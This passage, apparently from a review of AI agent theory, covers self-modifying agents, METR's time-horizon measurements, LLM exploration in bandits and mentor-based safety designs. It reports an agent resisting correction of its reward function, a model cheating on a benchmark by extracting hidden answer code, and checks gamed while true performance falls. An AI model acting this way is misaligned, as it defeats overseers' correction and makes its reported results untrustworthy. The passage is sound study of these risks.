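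The size of a model's errors also matters less than where they occur. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three world models on a single task and found that the one with the lowest one-step error was the worst planner for distant goals. Three models are too few to establish why. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) tested this more directly by adding noise to the variable indicating which of an agent's two goals was active. The agent failed in 43 of 240 episodes, in 35 of them by walking into a hazard, and the model's total prediction error did not indicate which episodes would fail. A worst-case bound assumes that every error occurs where it does the most harm, so it can greatly overestimate the loss of an agent whose errors mostly concern irrelevant details.

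### Agents that can rewrite themselves

An agent that can edit its own code, or influence the people who maintain it, may be able to change the policy it will follow later. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models this by giving every action two parts, one that affects the environment and one that selects the policy for the next step. The agent can switch to any policy that has a name in the model, and switching affects neither the environment nor the rewards.

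The behavior of an agent that can modify itself depends on how it evaluates the future. If it judges future events by the reward function it will have then, it does best by adopting one that always returns the maximum. If it predicts its future actions as though its policy could not change, it is indifferent to changes in its policy and may damage itself by accident. A third kind of agent predicts what its new policy would do and judges the results by its present reward function. Everitt and colleagues prove that if this agent starts out perfectly optimal, every policy it switches to also acts optimally in the situations it actually reaches. Switching to a worse policy would have a lower expected value, so a perfect optimizer never does it.

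Tětek and colleagues show that this protection disappears if the agent is only an ε-optimizer. At time t, its expected loss can be as large as

ε/γᵗ⁻¹,

up to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ). The proof is short. Suppose that the agent's policy at time t loses an expected δ compared with the policy it started with. Discounted back to the first step, this loss counts for γᵗ⁻¹δ. An ε-optimizer's total loss at the first step is at most ε, so δ is at most ε/γᵗ⁻¹.

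With ε = 0.01, the bound grows as follows:

| Step | Largest expected loss at γ = 0.9 (maximum 10) | At γ = 0.99 (maximum 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 1.7 | 0.016 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.027 |
| 500 | 10 | 1.5 |
| 918 | 10 | 100 |

An agent can come very close to these losses. If γ = 0.99 and an agent collects a reward of 1 on each of the first 917 steps, then switches permanently to a policy that collects nothing, the rewards it gives up are worth just under 0.01 when discounted to the first step. Unlike the agent that sits out the first billion rounds, this one passes any test of up to 917 steps but earns nothing afterward.

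Making the agent's choices more accurate only postpones the loss. At γ = 0.99, reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 delays total failure from step 918 to step 1,147. Lowering the discount factor makes total failure happen sooner, at step 67 when γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01. A short planning horizon therefore makes this problem worse, even though it protects an agent with a poor model.

Errors in rewards, beliefs or the discount factor don't grow in this way as long as the agent optimizes perfectly. Every policy it adopts is still optimal by its own almost correct standards, so the earlier bounds hold at every step. This assumes that the agent's knowledge stays almost correct while it rewrites itself. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) points out that an agent may also change the family of models it learns with. If that family can grow without limit, finite data no longer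 guarantees that what the agent learns will generalize.

Tětek and colleagues require the self-modifying agent to be an ε-optimizer only at the start, but they assume that an agent unable to modify itself remains one in every situation. This difference, rather than self-modification itself, explains the growth in loss. A fixed policy that counts its steps could also work for 917 steps and then stop. The theorem therefore shows that testing the initial agent reveals little about its successors.

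It also matters why the designer discounts. If the designer truly cares about the discounted value at the first step, the total loss is at most 0.01, which is not a problem. Tětek and colleagues are concerned with the more likely case, in which designers care about the long run but discount because planning for it is too hard.

Tětek and colleagues analyze only the worst case, and they say that not every such agent will do this badly. The worst case requires the agent's errors to keep favoring harmful changes, whereas a realistic agent might make large errors only rarely. The model also lets the agent adopt any policy at any time. No present system can do this, but they suspect that limited abilities could add up to something similar over a long period.

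The model also includes no way for anyone to correct the agent. If an outside check restored the original guarantee every 100 steps, the expected loss at γ = 0.99 would never exceed 0.027, provided that the check worked and the agent permitted it. Everitt and colleagues note that their third kind of agent resists changes to its reward function, even if its designers wrote that function incorrectly. They also warn that the agent may remove its own exploration, since exploring usually lowers expected reward. The limit guarantees for agents such as the Thompson sampler depend on that exploration.

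*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) examines checks that accept or reject each proposed change to a program. It proves that if the proposals can refer to the check itself, no check that always finishes can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. An exhaustive check is possible when both the evaluation and the number of proposals are limited, but it guarantees improvement only on the score it measures. The paper shows that a series of accepted changes can raise that score in every round while the true score falls.

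## How current AI agents perform as tasks get longer

Worst-case bounds describe the most damage that small errors could do over a long plan, but the damage they do in practice has to be measured. Most current AI agents are language models that operate a computer. A program called a scaffold runs the commands the model outputs and returns the results, so these agents fit the usual loop of actions and observations.

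### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes with 50 percent success. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do, so the horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long it can keep running.

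METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that times of one hour and four hours count as two hours. The agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/T₅₀)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, T₅₀ is the 50 percent horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The tasks are self-contained problems from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score.

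*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's newest results, from a suite with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Cotra (2026) cites the two Opus estimates below in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

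| Model | Released | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | about 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week |

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Faisal gives the recent doubling time as 3.6 months.

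The estimates get less precise as they grow. For Opus 4.6, Cotra gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper bound is about 12 times the lower, a gap equal to more than a year of progress if the estimates double every four months. METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 of them take eight hours or more, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite. The November suite covers longer tasks, but according to Faisal, most of its human completion times are estimates.

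*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis, treating the human task times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less stable. If the human times are systematically wrong by as much as one person differs from another, horizons shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from 5 to 28 hours. METR may also have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which could bias the trend too, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this.

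Some agents also pass tasks by cheating. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated runs with cheating.

### The constant-hazard model

A 50 percent success rate is too low for most work. At 80 percent reliability, METR put GPT-5's horizon at only 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon, because estimating one would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

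Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed a simple model that would supply the missing figures. Suppose an agent runs the same risk of a fatal error in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. Its chance of success then halves with every additional T₅₀ of length:

P(success) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

The same arithmetic applies when length is counted in steps. An agent that gets each step right with probability 0.99 has a chance of 0.99⁶⁹, or about one half, of finishing 69 steps without an error. At 0.999 per step, it has the same chance of finishing 693 steps, so cutting the error rate by a factor of ten lets the agent complete tasks ten times longer with the same reliability. Under this model, the 80 percent horizon is always 32 percent of the 50 percent horizon, and the 99 percent horizon is always a sixty-ninth of it.

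For GPT-5, this predicts an 80 percent horizon of 44 minutes, well above METR's 25. The logistic curve that passes through METR's two figures falls more gently than Ord's:

| Human time for the task | Constant hazard | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 97% | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 88% | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 9 hours | 6% | 24% |
| 18 hours | 0.4% | 16% |

This test is imperfect because both of METR's horizons come from a fitted curve and the suite has few long tasks, where the two columns differ most. The repeated attempts at each task provide a better test. If an agent had the same even chance of success on every task of about two hours, six runs would all succeed or all fail on about 3 percent of those tasks. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

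So one failure rate for all tasks is wrong, but each task could still have its own constant rate. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and 20 hours on the other half. It then succeeds on 77 percent of 25-minute tasks, 48 percent of tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes, and 27 percent of 18-hour tasks. These rates are close to GPT-5's at the shorter lengths and somewhat too high at the longest. Such an agent fails on more short tasks, and completes more long ones, than a single failure rate with the same 50 percent horizon would predict.

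The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of an agent's risk of failure. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that difficulty is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. If the hazard were constant, by contrast, an agent with a half-life of 10 minutes would succeed on 87 percent of 2-minute tasks but only 12.5 percent of 30-minute ones. Fithian concludes that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises almost steadily with the logarithm of human time, so the doublings in time horizon over the past year or so are at least comparable with one another.

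OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) includes internal figures that allow a rough check on newer agents. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, OpenAI's agents complete 46 percent of research tasks that take two to four hours. Under a constant hazard, that implies an 80 percent horizon of around 50 minutes. Faisal reports a horizon of 16 minutes from an analysis of OpenAI's data. If both numbers describe the same agents, the constant-hazard model again overestimates success on short tasks, and by more than it did for GPT-5. A mixture of tasks is again a plausible reason. Udinmwen reports that the agents succeeded on 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed on 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

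### Recovering from errors

In the simple version of the model, every error is fatal. Suppose instead that an agent makes an error on 1 percent of its steps but notices and repairs nine errors in ten. Only one step in a thousand then ruins the task, and the length of task the agent can finish half the time rises from 69 steps to 693. If each repair takes 20 steps, repairs use up about 18 percent of the run, and the agent still completes about 570 steps of the task itself.

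Checks between stages help even more. Suppose a task has ten stages of 69 steps each, and an agent is 99 percent reliable per step. If it never repairs anything, it finishes all ten stages about once in a thousand tries. If a dependable test follows each stage and the agent can redo any stage that fails, it always finishes eventually, after an average of 20 stage attempts. This works only if errors are reversible. An agent that deletes the only copy of its data in stage three is in a trap, because redoing the stage can't restore the data.

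Redoing a stage also relies on the next attempt having a fresh chance of success, and GPT-5's results suggest that it often doesn't. GPT-5 never succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon. If it always succeeds on another third and succeeds half the time on the rest, six attempts and a perfect test raise its overall success rate from 50 percent to about 66 percent. If every attempt had an independent 50 percent chance of success, six attempts would raise the rate to 98 percent. Retrying corrects occasional mistakes, but it helps little when the agent lacks an ability the task requires.

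### Work without an automatic check

METR's software tasks have clear success criteria, so an agent can often tell when it has made a mistake. Developers can also use such criteria as a reward in training. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) links the recent gains in coding and mathematics to this kind of reinforcement learning, which is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

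METR's November update included a few tasks of that sort. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Claude Opus 5.5 was still graded "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. With so few tasks, it is hard to say how quickly this kind of ability is improving.

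Tests on ordinary office work show similar results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research organization Epoch AI. The six included the two models that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, but none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap between 80 percent horizons on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google and the horizons estimated from METR's chart for models of the same capability. The estimated horizon is 33 times as long as the real one at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google, where Faisal puts the real horizon at about nine minutes.

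Naam is right that nobody should read METR's chart as a forecast for office work, but the ratios overstate the case against METR's measurements. The longer horizons in the comparison were converted from Epoch's index rather than measured by METR, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. METR describes its tasks as much cleaner than most paid work. It compares the agent with a new employee or contractor who lacks background knowledge of the project, and says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an agent can do a professional's eight-hour day. The practical difference is still very large. Even if an agent has a 50% chance of completing a week of tidy work, an employer who needs an 80% success rate may be able to delegate only minutes of messy work to it.

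### What agents gain from more time

Some long tasks have no set finishing point, so researchers can use them to measure how an agent's results change with its time budget. *RE-Bench* (Wijk et al., 2024) compared agents with human experts on seven open-ended problems in machine learning engineering. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the humans. With eight hours, the humans scored slightly higher. With 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the humans scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents produced useful results quickly but gained little from more time.

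Agents have improved a great deal since then, and METR now includes RE-Bench problems in its time-horizon suite. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, mainly because of its performance on the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a newer research task.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment that comes closer to producing a curve of results over time. METR randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave each participant eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, a task much like one of the original RE-Bench problems. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached after eight, a 1.8x speedup.

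That is good evidence of faster progress within a working day. It does not show whether the newer agents would still fall behind on a long budget, because people were steering them and the comparison was between two models. A working-week horizon makes it likely that the 2024 crossover has moved well beyond eight hours, but it does not determine where the new crossover is, because a model can pass a fixed threshold on long tasks and still stop improving soon afterwards.

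### Language models as bandit players

In METR's tests, the model's weights stay fixed during a task. The agent keeps what it learns only in its context (the text it has to work from) or in files it has written, and it starts the next task without any of this. Horizons have grown because developers released new models, so the time axis of METR's chart shows release dates, whereas the limit theorems are about a single agent that keeps running. A long horizon is evidence that an agent is competent over a finite run, now up to about a week of human work, but not that its shortfall shrinks with experience.

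A bandit problem tests learning more directly, because an agent can do well only by using its own results. In early tests in 2024, Krishnamurthy and colleagues tried 32 prompt designs and found only one that led to reliable exploration, according to *DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026). That design used GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning and a summary of past results prepared outside the model.

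In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied and colleagues (2025) found that models commit early to the best option seen so far, and that they often reason correctly about what to do and then do something else. Training the models by reinforcement learning on their own reasoning increased exploration and narrowed the gap between reasoning and action.

Gurjar and colleagues tested Llama-3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, on a 500-step bandit problem. Judging from the regret figures, the best machine gave 0.2 more reward per pull than the others, so the largest possible regret was 100. They ran each version of the model 20 times and each classical rule 1,000 times. A run counts as failed if the agent never pulled the best machine in the last 250 steps.

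| Method | Regret after 500 steps | Failed runs | Pulls of the best machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 17.6 | 1% | 82% |
| Thompson sampling | 25.7 | 0% | 74% |
| Llama with DORA | 28.7 | 0% | 70% |
| Llama, temperature 1.5 | 34.6 | 0% | 68% |
| Llama, falling temperature | 37.2 | 0% | 70% |
| Greedy with occasional random pulls | 45.0 | 23% | 55% |
| Greedy | 48.5 | 47% | 52% |
| Llama, temperature 1 | 86.9 | 85% | 13% |
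| Llama, temperature 0 | 90.0 | 90% | 10% |

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each next word. At temperature 0, the figures are consistent with the model choosing one machine at the start of each run and never switching. It chose the best machine in 2 of 20 runs and lost the maximum of 100 in each of the other 18.

Llama at low temperature did worse than every classical rule within 500 steps, so it already fails in the short run. Its behavior was worse than greedy. A greedy rule at least leaves a machine whose record falls behind another's, and in this test it lost about half as much as the model did. Greedy choice can win over a short run, but only if the agent responds to its results.

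Raising the temperature to 1.5 cut regret by more than 60 percent, but the model then kept choosing inferior machines and produced more invalid answers. Temperature is a clumsy way to explore because it acts on single words. Two different sentences can describe the same action, while "open the wooden door" and "open the wooden box" differ by one word and have different results.

DORA, the method that Gurjar and colleagues propose, randomizes over whole actions. It prompts the model for a list of candidate actions and gives each a score s, which is high if the model gave its words a high average probability and no single word was very improbable. It then picks a candidate with probability proportional to e^(λs). In the bandit, λ rises from 0 to 40 over the run, so all candidates are equally likely at the start, and by the end a candidate that scores 0.1 more than another is about 55 times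 as likely to be picked.

This reduced regret by 68 percent compared with temperature 0 and by 17 percent compared with temperature 1.5, but regret was still 63 percent higher than UCB's. The method also helped outside bandits, raising the score of another small model, Qwen-2.5 7B, from 31.4 to 45.5 percent in TextWorld, a set of text games in which the agent has to find ingredients and follow recipes.

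These results do not carry over directly to the agents at the top of METR's chart. Both models are small, and a current coding agent could write UCB1 in a few lines and use it to make the choices. The bandit test does not measure whether such an agent would think to do this in the middle of a long task, where nothing labels the situation as a bandit problem.

Low failure rates in this test are also limited evidence of convergence. Even if none of 20 runs fails, the true failure rate could be as high as 14 percent (at 95 percent confidence). A run can also avoid failure, as defined here, without converging. For example, if Llama at temperature 1.5 kept pulling the best machine 68 percent of the time, it would lose about 65 in reward over every further 1,000 steps, so its regret would grow linearly.

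DORA's schedule depends on the length of the run, much like the greedy rules tuned to a known horizon. By the end, the agent almost always picks the action with the highest score. That score measures the model's confidence in its own words rather than what the machines have paid. If the confidence is misplaced, the agent keeps repeating the mistake as the run gets longer. Gurjar and colleagues found similar gains at other run lengths, but they do not prove a regret bound.

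Another remedy, a 2026 system called OLIVIA, leaves the model's weights unchanged and selects actions with a rule based on upper confidence bounds. This should keep the agent from committing early to one option, but the rule cannot select a good action that is missing from the options it is given.

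## Relying on a mentor while learning

Exploring more makes an agent less likely to settle on a bad slot machine, but when mistakes are permanent, it also gives the agent more chances to make a fatal one. Some theorists have therefore studied agents that can hand control to a mentor, a trusted human or program that already knows how to avoid the worst mistakes.

### Eventual safety and early safety

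Michael Cohen raised the problem in an online post, *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*. Cohen had shown that, under some assumptions, a certain agent becomes harmless in the limit with probability 1, but wanted a result that covers an agent's whole lifetime.

The post gives a reason this may be too much to ask. An agent that correctly learns from evidence what people value can learn almost any values, so some sequence of observations would presumably convince it that everyone is better off dead. Cosmic rays could flip bits in its memory to produce exactly this sequence. The chance is tiny but positive, so nobody can prove that the agent is safe for its entire life with probability 1. The argument doesn't apply in the limit, because the share of flipped bits settles at a very low level, which a competent learner should be able to handle.

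Cohen was willing to accept the risk from cosmic rays, and asked whether there is anything stronger than asymptotic safety to aim for. Requiring a guarantee to hold with probability exactly 1 is clearly too strict. If a disaster requires 100 particular bits to flip, each independently with a probability of one in a trillion, its probability is 10⁻¹²⁰⁰, which is still not zero. One commenter suggested a PAC-type bound, in which the chance that the agent is still far from optimal at step T shrinks as T grows. They thought this was probably possible in MDPs but not in general environments.

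A PAC bound would set a step T by which the agent should become safe, but it would guarantee nothing about the agent's behavior before then. If "optimal" means the best available from the agent's current situation, an agent could even meet the bound by falling into a trap before step T. Vanessa Kosoy, another participant, pointed to a different design that she described as safe "not just asymptotically". It addresses the early period by letting a mentor make the risky decisions.

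### Delegating when unsure

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) begins with a version of the heaven and hell problem, where an agent cannot find the good action by trial and error without risking an irreversible loss.

Kosoy's agent has a finite list of hypotheses about an MDP. Each hypothesis describes both how the environment responds and how the mentor chooses actions. At every step, the agent either acts or delegates. If it delegates, the mentor picks the action, and the agent sees which action it was and what followed. The algorithm works like this:

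1. Draw a hypothesis at random according to the current weights, as in Thompson sampling, and plan to follow its optimal policy for a fixed number of steps.
2. Before each action, check whether the mentor might take that action here under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, take it. If not, delegate.
3. Update the weights, using the mentor's action as evidence too.
4. Discard any hypothesis whose weight has fallen below a threshold, η.

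The mentor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state it must have a probability greater than ε of taking an action that is optimal in the long run. Kosoy calls such a mentor ε-sane.

In the heaven and hell example, the agent considers two hypotheses about which action is safe, each with a mentor who takes the safe action. The agent draws one hypothesis and plans the action that is safe under it. The mentor would never take that action if the other hypothesis were true, so the agent delegates to the mentor. The mentor's choice rules out the wrong hypothesis, so the agent learns which action is fatal without trying it and needs no more help.

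A mentor can be ε-sane without being good. The bandit with machines A and B has no traps, so a mentor that chooses by coin toss is ε-sane for any ε below 0.5. An agent that always delegated to this mentor would earn 0.45 per pull, but Kosoy's guarantee is relative to the best policy, which earns 0.5.

In the discussion of Cohen's post, someone asked whether the agent takes an action only if it has already seen the human take it in the same state. Kosoy replied that it also generalizes from what it has seen, because each hypothesis predicts what the mentor would do in states that have not come up yet. The regret bound therefore depends on the number of hypotheses and not on the number of states. With values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the agent's regret is at most

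C × [N⁶ × ln N × (1/ε + A) × (τ + 1) × (1 − γ)]^(1/4),

where N is the number of hypotheses, A is the number of actions, τ measures how much a recoverable mistake can cost, and C is an unspecified constant.

This bound counts losses from the first step and compares the agent with a policy that never entered a trap. But it is informative only when the horizon is very long. With 10 hypotheses, 2 actions, ε = 0.1, τ = 0 and C = 1, it is vacuous until the horizon, 1/(1 − γ), exceeds about 28 million steps. It limits the loss to a tenth of the maximum only at about 280 billion steps. In heaven and hell, the agent needs to delegate only once, so the bound can be extremely pessimistic.

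### Why longer plans call for more caution

The threshold η determines how much doubt the agent can have and still act alone. Suppose a hypothesis with a weight of 0.05 implies that the mentor would never take a certain action. If η is 0.1, the agent has discarded that hypothesis and may take the action, but if η is 0.01, it delegates to the mentor.

A high threshold reduces the number of delegations but makes the agent more likely to discard the true hypothesis. The agent may then enter a trap and lose everything that would have followed. A longer horizon doesn't make this loss a smaller share of the total, because the trap lasts until the horizon ends. The loss from delegating does shrink as a share of the total, because the expected number of delegations is at most of order ln N/(ηε).

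The best threshold therefore falls as the horizon lengthens, in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4). Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999999 makes the horizon 10,000 times longer and lowers the threshold by a factor of ten. The number of delegations grows by about the same factor.

Since η depends on γ, the designer has to choose the horizon in advance, as with the greedy rules tuned to the length of a run. The proof also covers only finite MDPs. To extend the result, Kosoy suggested assuming that the mentor never strays so far from the best course that returning would take too long. One participant objected that this is usually impossible in the real world. Kosoy answered that most superficially reasonable actions have no important irreversible consequences, so the assumption could hold approximately. This seems plausible for office work, but much less so for surgery.

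### The Golden Handcuffs agent

Ebtekar and Cohen drop the restriction to MDPs. Their Golden Handcuffs agent usually acts as AIXI does, but its mixture includes environments with rewards as low as −L, even though true rewards lie between 0 and 1.

After a long run of good rewards, such an agent has little to gain from trying anything new and a lot to lose. Suppose it expects 0.5 per step and is considering a plan that will give either 1 per step or the worst possible reward forever. The plan looks attractive if the probability of disaster is below 50 percent when the worst reward is 0, but only if it is below 4.5 percent when the worst reward is −10.

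Two triggers hand control to a mentor:

- **Low expected value.** If the agent's estimate of the best value it can get is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the next action. With L = 10, an agent that otherwise expects 0.5 per step hands over once it puts the probability of permanent disaster at about 14 percent.
- **Chance.** At step t, with probability t^(−1/3), the agent picks a mentor at random and follows it for ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps. This replaces the agent's own exploration and shows it what the mentors can achieve.

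Both the low-value handovers and the random ones become rare in the long run. If the true rewards are never negative, the expected number of low-value handovers over all time is at most L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight of the true environment. For L = 10, γ = 0.99 and w = 2⁻¹⁰, that is about 6,900 steps. The random handovers take much longer to fade. At γ = 0.99, they alone give these figures:

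| Step | Chance of a random handover | Length of handover | Share of steps under a mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 115 steps | 93% |
| 1 million | 1% | 230 steps | 70% |
| 1 billion | 0.1% | 345 steps | 26% |
| 1 trillion | 0.01% | 461 steps | 4% |

Over any run that a person could watch, this is mostly a mentor with an apprentice.

### When the performance guarantee takes effect

Ebtekar and Cohen measure performance against the best mentor. Let dₜ be the amount by which the agent's value at step t falls short of what that mentor would get from the same history, or zero if the agent is ahead. With a single mentor, the expected sum of dₜ² over the first T steps is at most

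T^(2/3) × [ln T/(4(1 − γ)) + 4(L + 2)² ln(1/w) + 6(L + 1)²]
+ T^(1/3) × 12(L + 1)²/(1 − γ)²
+ 8L(L + 1)² ln(1/w)/(1 − γ)³.

It follows that the number of steps at which the agent is noticeably worse than the mentor grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + ε), for any ε above zero. Ebtekar and Cohen describe this as regret of order T^(2/3 + ε). Cohen and Hutter gave no rate for their earlier mentored agent.

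Since dₜ is never more than 1, the sum can't exceed T, and the bound is vacuous until it is less than T. With L = 10, γ = 0.99 and w = 2⁻¹⁰, the last line alone comes to 67 billion. The whole bound falls below T only after about 5.5 × 10¹¹ steps, or 17,000 years at one step per second. Guaranteeing a typical (root-mean-square) shortfall of 0.1 takes about 2 × 10¹⁷ steps.

A shorter horizon barely reduces the delay, because most of it comes from the terms that involve L and w. At γ = 0.9 the bound is still vacuous for about 10¹¹ steps. Adding mentors lengthens the delay, since the agent samples each one less often. With four equally likely mentors, the delay is about 3 × 10¹⁴ steps. The agent probably does much better early on than the bound suggests, if only because the mentor makes most of the decisions.

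### Events without precedent

The safety theorem has no such waiting period. It concerns events, meaning any condition on the history that a program can check, such as "the agent has just switched off its own log". Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that checks for the event. If

L ≥ 2^(K + C),

where C is a constant that does not depend on the event, the agent never brings the event about by its own choice until a mentor has done so.

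The proof makes good use of Leike's dogmatic prior. For every ordinary environment, the mixture also contains an altered copy that behaves identically until the event occurs and then makes every reward −L. Until the event occurs, the two predict the same experience, so the copy's weight relative to the original stays at or above a constant times 2⁻ᴷ. If L is large enough, even this small weight lowers the value of any action that triggers the event to −1 or less. The agent acts for itself only when its best option is worth more than −1, so it never chooses such an action.

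The argument uses only the weights in the prior, so it holds from the first step, before the agent has learned anything. The agent is most cautious at the start. It can cause the nth occurrence of an event itself only if n × (log₂(n + 1))² exceeds L × 2^(−K − C). The trivial event "another step has begun" occurs at every step and has a very short program. Ignoring the constants, an agent with L = 2²⁰ (about a million) therefore leaves roughly its first 6,500 steps to the mentors.

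This covers the early life that concerned Cohen in the post, at least for an agent that runs exactly as designed (a cosmic ray could still flip the bits that implement the trigger). But the protection requires a very large L. At L = 10, the value in the earlier calculation, K + C can be at most 3 bits, which excludes practically every event anyone might care about. At L = 2²⁰ it can be 20 bits, still very little, and the performance bound is vacuous for about 5 × 10⁴⁰ steps. So the theorems do not guarantee both useful safety and useful performance within the same realistic run.

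Another gap is that the agent's prior is uncomputable, and a learned substitute may be least accurate in the rare situations where the trigger has to work. Ebtekar and Cohen note that one can adjust the prior to guard only against events that a program can check quickly, but the resulting algorithm is still very slow.

The theorem also gives little protection against harm that has no short description, because each extra bit doubles the required L. It doesn't rule out harm that isn't new, either. If L is 1,000 times the minimum for some event, the agent can't cause the event itself before the 37th occurrence, but the theorem allows it after that. A slow deterioration made up of familiar steps might never count as unprecedented.

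The agent is as cautious about good novelties as it is about bad ones. If no mentor can achieve something and it has a short enough description, the agent will not achieve it either. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent might build a successor without the same restrictions, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

### The mentor as the benchmark

An agent that only has to match its mentor can avoid whatever the mentor avoids, whereas an agent that has to match the best policy in every general environment must eventually try everything, including fatal actions. The value of a guarantee that the agent will match its mentor depends on how well the mentor performs.

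*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) defines regret as the mentor's probability of getting through a whole run without a catastrophe, minus the agent's. If the mentor has a one in a thousand risk of catastrophe per step, its probability of getting through 10,000 steps is only 0.00005. No agent's regret can exceed that, so every agent has low regret, however badly it performs. If the mentor's risk is one in a million per step, it gets through 99 percent of the time, and an agent needs to be almost as safe to have low regret.

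They also show that having a safe mentor is not enough. In their worst case, the agent sees a number between 0 and 1 at each step and has to choose between two actions. The range is divided into many small sections, and the agent can't use help in one section to work out the right action in another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, the run lasts a million steps, and the agent has asked for help in very few sections. It guesses wrong about half the time. Each wrong guess carries at most a 1 in 20,000 risk of catastrophe, but over the whole run the agent has only about a 1 in 270,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe, even though the mentor is perfectly safe. Any agent whose rate of asking for help goes to zero can fail like this, unless the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn.

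When the mentor is learnable, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) obtains a regret bound on reward, even with infinitely many states, with traps and without resets. Before taking an action, the agent asks for help if it has never seen the mentor take that action in a state close enough to the current one. The paper assumes that an action that is right in one state is nearly as good in similar states. As in Kosoy's algorithm, the agent is more cautious in longer runs. If a single number describes the state, the agent tolerates a distance of 0.1 in a run of 100 steps but only 0.001 in a run of a million.

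For states described by n numbers, both the regret and the number of requests are at most of order T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)), apart from logarithms. Ignoring constants, the bound for a million-step run is about 32,000 requests when n is 1 and about 530,000 when n is 10. Plaut and colleagues concede that the growth is barely sublinear when n is large, and that the method needs a perfect measure of how similar two states are.

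The starting point of the comparison also matters. Plaut and colleagues run the agent and the mentor separately from the same starting state, so if the mentor goes to heaven and the agent to hell, the agent's regret is almost T. Ebtekar and Cohen measure dₜ from the agent's own history, so an agent in hell has a shortfall of zero, as it does under asymptotic optimality. Their performance theorem therefore does not penalize falling into a trap, and the safety theorem has to rule it out separately.

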